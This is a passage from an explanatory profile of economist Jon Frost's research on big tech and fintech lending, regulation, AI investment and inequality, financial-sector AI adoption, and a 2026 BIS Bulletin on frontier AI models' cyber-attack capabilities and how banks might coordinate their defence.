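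Gaps that large are hard to attribute to a small loan. Merchants who expect a busy season have more reason to use their credit line than those who expect a quiet one. The regressions controlled for credit score, age and gender, but not for these expectations.

For Ant Financial, the economists had nearly 2.2 million observations and found much smaller gaps. The number of products grew 13 percentage points faster among firms that borrowed than among those that did not. The difference was about 9 points between all firms with access to credit, whether or not they used it, and firms that were not eligible. Firms' decisions about whether to borrow don't affect this second comparison, but Ant granted access based on its own scores, which presumably favoured firms with good prospects.

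The final article left this part out. When Popov asked how borrowing affected firms, Gambacorta said another paper had found good causal results by comparing firms just above and just below the cut-off for credit, though only for a very small subset of firms. IDB Invest, the private-sector arm of the Inter-American Development Bank, later studied Mercado Libre's lending in Argentina, using data on more than a million companies from 2018 to 2020, and found that small firms sold 30% more on the platform after getting credit. This figure is more believable, but the study was done with the lender, and sales on one platform can rise because a merchant moves business there from elsewhere.

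### The credit database

The 2019 article had big tech figures for one year. To follow this lending over time, Frost, Cornelli and Gambacorta joined Raghavendra Rau, Robert Wardrop and Tania Ziegler of the CCAF. They combined the CCAF's data on lending platforms with hand-collected figures for big techs. According to Money and Banking's *Big tech, fintech and the future of credit* (2020), the resulting dataset covers 100 countries from 2013 to 2019, with 37 companies classified as big techs.

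In *Fintech and big tech credit* (2020), Cornelli, Frost and colleagues estimated that fintech platforms lent $223 billion in 2019 and big tech companies lent $572 billion. China, the United States and the United Kingdom were the largest markets for fintech credit. Big tech credit was growing fast in China, Japan, Korea, Southeast Asia and parts of Africa and Latin America. These totals count new loans over a year, so a three-month loan that a merchant renews all year counts four times. This makes the sector look larger compared with banks than its outstanding loans would.

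The journal version of *Fintech and big tech credit* (2023) used data from 79 countries from 2013 to 2018. As in the 2019 article, digital lending was larger in countries that were richer, where banks charged higher mark-ups and where bank regulation was less strict. It was also larger where doing business was easier, courts were more efficient and companies had to disclose more to investors. Cornelli and colleagues concluded that digital lending seemed to complement other lending rather than replace it.

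Data from a panel of countries over several years are better evidence than data from a single year, but they still show only correlations. Countries with good courts and developed financial markets usually have many other advantages for lenders. The finding on bank branches also changed. In 2019, a lack of branches was associated with more big tech credit but had no clear link with fintech credit, whereas the 2020 paper linked it to more fintech credit. A short version by Cornelli and colleagues in 2021 treated the Covid-19 pandemic as a test for this kind of lending, which had grown in good times.

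### Who uses the new lenders?

In *The fintech gender gap*, a follow-up study first published in 2021, Sharon Chen, Sebastian Doerr, Frost, Gambacorta and Shin used survey data from 28 countries. They found that 29% of men used fintech products and services, compared with 21% of women, and that a gap existed in almost every country. Part of the gap reflected women's lower willingness to try new financial technology. The gap suggests that new services will not automatically reach everyone banks have neglected, but it does not show that online lenders turn women down more often, because the survey measured use of fintech in general.

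In *The impact of fintech lending on credit access for U.S. small businesses* (2022), Cornelli, Frost, Gambacorta and Julapa Jagtiani of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia examined individual loans that two platforms, Funding Circle and LendingClub, made in the United States between 2016 and 2019. The platforms lent more in postal areas with high unemployment and many business bankruptcies, and their own scores predicted repayment better than traditional credit scores did.

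This is useful support for the Argentine result because it comes from a richer country with well-developed credit bureaus. Neither platform has a marketplace from which it could exclude defaulters, so better prediction does not seem to require that power. But these loans were also made during an economic expansion, and lending in a struggling area before a recession does not yet prove that the lender has priced the risk correctly.

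### Stability, competition and privacy

The features that make big techs useful lenders also make them hard to regulate. A platform with more users has more data, which can improve its services and attract more users. By the time of the 2019 article, Alipay and WeChat Pay handled 94% of mobile payments in China. In *Big techs in finance* (2023), Doerr, Frost and colleagues argued that these companies can make finance more efficient and reach more people, but can also quickly dominate markets, discriminate between customers and harm privacy. Regulators therefore face a trade-off between financial stability, competition and data privacy.

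If a government makes a platform share its merchants' sales records with other lenders, the platform loses some market power, but more companies then hold private data. Banning such sharing protects privacy but leaves the platform as the only lender that can judge a merchant without a credit history. Opening the market to many new lenders increases competition, but some of these lenders may win customers by taking risks that endanger their business in a downturn.

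*Big Techs vs Banks* (Gambacorta, Khalil and Parigi, 2022) models how firms choose between lenders that offer different degrees of privacy. Firms of intermediate risk may choose the big tech, which can prevent some wasteful defaults, while the safest firms prefer a bank loan. In this model, more privacy does not always make lending less efficient.

Financial rules mostly apply to activities, so a company needs one licence for payments and another for lending. In *Regulating big techs in finance* (2021), Carstens, Claessens, Shin and colleagues saw a case for additional rules that apply to a big tech as a whole, since its power comes from combining activities. Such rules deal with market power more directly than separate licences do, but they require financial, competition and data authorities to work together.

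### Big tech lending since 2019

Authorities in China, the largest market, were the first to act. They halted Ant's stock market listing in November 2020 and fined the company about 7 billion yuan in July 2023. Frost has continued to study who controls financial data. IDEAS lists a 2025 working paper on mergers between companies that hold such data and a 2026 study of open finance, in which customers can have their data passed to other providers.

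Mercado Libre had about $127 million in outstanding loans in Brazil, Argentina and Mexico in late 2017. By the third quarter of 2025 its loan book had grown to $11 billion, up 83% in a year, according to Zacks Equity Research's *Does MercadoLibre's Expanding Credit Book Signal Mounting Risk Ahead?* (2025). Credit cards made up a growing share of new lending, which also includes consumer loans. The 2017 test covered merchants, whose sales the company could watch and whose income passed through its accounts. Mercado Libre's advantage over a credit bureau is probably smaller with shoppers who only buy on the site.

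In Argentina, lenders of this kind register with the central bank (BCRA) as non-financial credit providers. BCRA's *Non-Financial Credit Providers Report* (2025) counted a record 517 of them in March 2025. Their outstanding loans reached 8 trillion pesos in January 2025, 54% more in real terms than six months earlier, and the share held by fintech companies rose from 16% to 21%.

Late payment has since become a public controversy there. In August 2026 CEPA, an Argentine research centre that had published reports on arrears, attacked a rival report that calls Mercado Pago "the best pupil, not the worst". CEPA alleges that Marcos Galperin, Mercado Libre's founder, was behind the report, and says he had earlier blamed the arrears on a public bank and on people who bought televisions for the World Cup. Neither side is neutral, so their claims cannot establish how well the company's scores have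 held up. Loss rates for the same kinds of borrowers as in 2017, sorted by both ratings, would provide the full-cycle test that Frost and colleagues asked for.

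## What has he written about artificial intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a small part of Frost's work. His BIS profile lists "technology and inequality" among his subjects, but not AI. His main contributions are to four joint works: a report from his time at the FSB secretariat, a working paper on incomes, a survey of financial firms and a Bulletin on cyber risk. He is a named author of only the working paper and the Bulletin. All four are a less direct guide to his own opinions than the bazooka paper, which he wrote alone.

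### The FSB's 2017 report

An annex to the Financial Stability Board's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services* (2017) names a drafting team of 23 people, mostly officials from central banks and regulators. Frost is one of two members from the FSB secretariat. The annex doesn't show who wrote which passages.

The team defined AI as computer systems that can do tasks that traditionally required human intelligence. They focused mainly on machine learning, in which an algorithm improves through experience with little or no human intervention. Financial firms were already using it to detect fraud, manage portfolios and economise on capital. The team had hardly any data on how widely firms used it, so they relied partly on workshops in San Francisco and Basel with financial institutions, AI companies and large technology firms.

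They worried, among other things, about dependence on outside suppliers. A few large technology companies were selling AI services, and financial firms had good reasons to choose the same ones, such as the suppliers' reputation and the ease of connecting with other systems. If one of these suppliers failed, many of its customers would be in trouble at the same time. Such a supplier might also operate beyond the reach of financial supervisors.

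The team also worried that many models were difficult or impossible to interpret. A bank may accept this while a model performs well, but neither the bank nor its supervisor can predict how the model will behave in a crisis. Many models had also been trained on data from years of calm markets, which are a poor guide to turbulent ones.

AI could create new links between institutions that seem independent. If a thousand funds use the same data and similar algorithms, a shock to the data could move all of them at once. Success can make this worse, because a strategy whose returns are unrelated to the rest of the market will attract imitators, and once enough funds have copied it, their returns move together.

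The report is hard to test because it balances opposite possibilities. AI might make trading strategies more varied or more alike, and large banks more or less important. An FSB group had found no evidence that robo-advisers, which give automated investment advice, were converging on the same algorithms or portfolios. The drafting team called their work "horizon-scanning", and it is best judged as a list of things to watch.

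### AI investment and inequality

*Artificial intelligence, services globalisation and income inequality* (Cornelli, Frost and Mishra, 2023) examines how investment in AI relates to the incomes of rich and poor households. Frost's interest in inequality went back to his study of Japanese monetary policy, and in 2022 he published an article on wealth inequality and financial technology with Leonardo and Romina Gambacorta.

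They assembled a panel of 86 countries from 2010 to 2019, using public and private sources on AI-related investment, real incomes, income shares and jobs. Higher AI investment was associated with higher inequality. It was linked to higher real incomes and a larger share of total income for the top decile, the tenth of households with the highest incomes, and to smaller shares for the bottom decile and the fifth decile, just below the middle. The link with inequality was especially strong for AI investment in robotics, network technology and real estate.

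A group's income can rise even as its share of the total falls. Suppose a country's total income grows from 100 to 110 while the income of its poorest tenth grows from 2 to 2.1. These households are better off, but their share has fallen from 2% to 1.9%.

AI investment was also associated with higher productivity and more exports of modern services, such as software. It was associated with lower overall employment, a shift from mid-skill jobs to high-skill and managerial ones, and a smaller share of national income going to workers. Cornelli, Frost and Mishra considered these results consistent with skill-biased technical change, in which new technology raises demand for skilled workers more than for others.

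The three economists reported associations, and their method cannot show that AI caused the inequality. Investors put money into AI where there are already software companies, strong universities and venture capital. Such places may have become more unequal for other reasons, including globalisation and the rise of a few dominant firms. Inequality could also have led to AI investment, since rich households supply much of the capital for new companies.

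AI investment in the 2010s was also small compared with most national economies, so it is hard to believe that it moved the incomes of whole deciles much by itself. It was probably partly a marker of a larger digital economy. Comparing countries can also miss effects that cross borders, for example when investment in one country pays for software that replaces workers in another.

Frost and Cornelli discussed the findings in a BIS podcast in December 2023. So far, IDEAS lists only one study that cites the paper, a 2026 paper on European firms by Gambacorta and others.

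The data end before the spread of generative AI, so the paper is now mainly a historical record. Newer evidence agrees with it only in part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes studies from Denmark and the United States that found no effect of AI on total employment, whereas the older data showed a contraction. But it also warns that AI may shift earnings from workers to owners of capital.

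AI may affect pay before it affects employment. Fortune (2026) reported on research by Sania Edlich and Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, who matched data on the use of Anthropic's AI model Claude with US wages in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found that workers were harmed through smaller raises rather than layoffs. Edlich and Slok used 2023 as their dividing line, so the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom could explain some of the slowdown in wage growth.

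Fortune also cited Morgan Stanley figures that show why a shift towards capital would favour the rich. The top fifth of earners own shares worth six times their yearly labour income, while the bottom 40% own shares worth roughly one year's labour income.

### A survey of financial firms and regulators

By 2026 there was far more information on how financial firms use AI than the FSB team had in 2017. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, published in April 2026, draws on a survey of 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions: 203 fintechs, 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI vendors and 130 central banks and other regulators.

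Frost, a research affiliate of the centre, is listed as "Jon Frost (BIS)" in the report's research team of more than 40 people. The foreword includes thanks to him and representatives of other partner institutions "for their partnership", but no description of what he did. The BIS supplied two short contributions, on AI supply chains and on making AI models explainable, but several other BIS staff were also on the team, so Frost may not have written either.

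Of the financial firms surveyed, 81% were adopting AI to some degree and 40% were at an advanced stage, compared with 20% of regulators. The most common uses were mostly internal, such as automating office processes and writing software. Only 14% of the firms considered AI transformational for their strategy.

Forty percent of respondents reported higher profits from AI, and 43% reported no change. These answers may be based on impressions as much as on accounts, since 55% of the financial firms also found the value of AI difficult to measure.

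The survey provides data on the FSB's long-standing concern about suppliers. Of the financial firms, 76% used OpenAI's models, and the top three cloud companies together served more than 80%. That is considerable concentration, though many firms use several suppliers and could perhaps switch if one failed. Among regulators, 43% were worried about concentration, compared with 28% of firms.

The groups also disagreed about who should answer for AI's mistakes. Among regulators, 38% placed the main responsibility on the financial firm using the AI, but only 18% of firms and 16% of vendors agreed. Firms and vendors most often wanted to decide case by case.

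Surveys of this kind probably overstate adoption, because organisations interested in AI have more reason to answer. This one had an average of about four respondents per jurisdiction, which is too few to say much about any particular country. The differences between groups are more useful than the exact percentages, provided that enthusiasts were equally likely to answer in each group.

### Cyber attackers and defenders

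Software engineering was the most mature use of AI in the CCAF survey, but people cannot review AI-written code as fast as AI produces it, according to the survey report. Frost's most substantial work on AI is about the security of such software. On 20 July 2026 the BIS published *A Mythos moment?*, a Bulletin by Iñaki Aldasoro, Raphael Auer, Frost and Fernando Pérez-Cruz about frontier AI, the most advanced models of the time.

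The title refers to Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and released only to selected partners. Mythos can find weaknesses in software and carry out complex cyber attacks with little human help. The Bulletin discusses whether this should change how people think about the safety of the systems that process payments and trades. Criminals often target banks, which are closely connected and depend on long chains of software, much of it from outside suppliers.

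The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on 95 narrow cyber tasks. Mythos passed 68.6% of attempts at the expert level, more than any earlier model, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a few weeks later, passed 71.4%. Both models also took over a whole simulated company network in some attempts. Trusted partners' early lead may therefore be short, because another company can soon release an equally capable model.

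#### One way in

The same tools can help defenders find and repair weaknesses. But Aldasoro and colleagues argued that defenders have the harder task, because they must protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. If AI makes it easier to find and use a way in, attackers may gain the advantage even when both sides adopt AI equally fast.

A simple calculation, which is not in the Bulletin, shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a bank has $n$ systems, and each has an independent probability $p$ of containing a usable weakness. The probability that at least one of them does is

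$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With 1,000 systems and a $p$ of 0.1%, $P$ is about 63%. If AI helps the bank halve $p$, $P$ falls only to about 39%. To bring $P$ down to 1%, the bank would have to make each system about a hundred times safer than it was at the start.

The calculation overstates the attacker's advantage in one respect. After getting in, an intruder usually has to reach something valuable without being noticed, and the bank may need to detect only one of the steps along the way. Defenders also benefit from scale, since a software company can write one repair for all its customers. The Bulletin's cautious claim that the costs "may favour attackers" therefore seems right.

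Aldasoro and colleagues also estimated that the computing for a full attack costs $5,000–$10,000 with Mythos, about a fifth of that with other frontier models, and as little as $50–$100 with the cheapest ones. These are costs per attempt, but attackers care about the cost per success, so a cheap model is a serious threat only if it is also reasonably good at the task. For example, a $10,000 attempt that works one time in five would cost an average of $50,000 per success, while a $100 attempt that works one time in a thousand would cost $100,000.

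#### What the data show

The Bulletin's main data come from a US government database of publicly reported software vulnerabilities. Those that score at least 9 out of 10 for severity count as critical. The number of critical vulnerabilities rose from about seven a day in 2018–21 to 10 a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. Monthly security fixes for the Firefox web browser also rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos.

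Aldasoro and colleagues suggested that both increases in vulnerabilities may relate to the arrival of new AI coding tools. They cautioned that the counts also reflect the growth of the software industry and the security research community. The timing also fits imperfectly, because the daily count was broadly stable from 2022 to 2025 while AI coding tools improved greatly. The latest figure covers only about seven weeks, because the data end on 18 May.

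It is also unclear whether a higher count is bad news. The database records weaknesses that people have found and reported, not attacks. If defenders are finding old flaws faster, the count will rise while software becomes safer. The Firefox figure fits this explanation, but it covers only one product. Aldasoro and colleagues left open whether fixes will continue at the higher rate or decline as fewer bugs remain.

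Evidence on actual attacks is weaker. Reported data breaches rose significantly in 2025, and a growing share involved automated rather than human action. Those figures predate Mythos, and they contain little information about the tools used, since attackers don't report their attacks.

The Bulletin also looked at the share prices of cyber security companies. For each company $i$ on day $t$, it calculated an abnormal return, the part of the price change that the wider market does not explain:

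$$AR_{i,t} = r_{i,t} - (\hat{\alpha}_i + \hat{\beta}_i r_{m,t})$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the share's return and $r_{m,t}$ is the Nasdaq 100's return. The coefficients $\hat{\alpha}_i$ and $\hat{\beta}_i$ describe how the share normally moves with the index, based on data from December 2025 to March 2026. Suppose $\hat{\alpha}_i$ is zero and a share normally moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the index. If the index falls by 1% and the share falls by 5%, the abnormal return is −3.8%.

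Cumulative abnormal returns in the days after the announcement were sharply negative for a number of these companies. This is surprising at first, because more dangerous attacks should increase demand for protection. Many observers concluded that investors expected AI to make existing security products obsolete. Aldasoro and colleagues mentioned a more benign possibility, that AI will help firms defend themselves while buying less from specialists. Share prices are not enough to determine which explanation is right, and neither explanation shows whether banks are now in more danger.

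#### The case for working together

Aldasoro and colleagues argued in the Bulletin that firms using the same software may invest too little in finding and disclosing its weaknesses, and that this justifies government action through coordinated scanning and information-sharing. Suppose 50 banks use the same program, a flaw in it would cost each of them $1 million on average, and finding the flaw costs $3 million. No bank would pay for the search alone, even though the flaw threatens losses of $50 million in total. If the banks split the cost equally, each would pay $60,000.

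They wanted banks, central banks and supervisors to work with national security agencies so that defenders get access to frontier models before attackers do. They also proposed that operators of important financial systems help test new models, and that emergency exercises include failures at software suppliers and faster attacks. The finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7 countries had already committed in May 2026 to share more information.

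The economic argument is convincing for widely used code. It is weaker for old software that a bank built for itself, because the bank gets more of the benefit of checking it and already has a reason to pay. The Bulletin acknowledges that complex software makes repairs harder to install, so scanning could find flaws faster than banks can fix them. The Bulletin does not estimate what coordinated scanning would cost or propose who should pay for it.

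Cooperation across borders may be the hardest part. Aldasoro and colleagues acknowledged that geopolitics limits what governments will tell each other about threats. Banks may also hesitate to reveal their weaknesses, which is presumably why the Bulletin recommends secure channels and better legal protection for those who share information.

The Bulletin's test scores and prices are dated because developers have since released newer models, but its argument about incentives does not depend on any particular model. On 9 November 2026, for example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, a generally available version of the same model with stronger cyber security safeguards.
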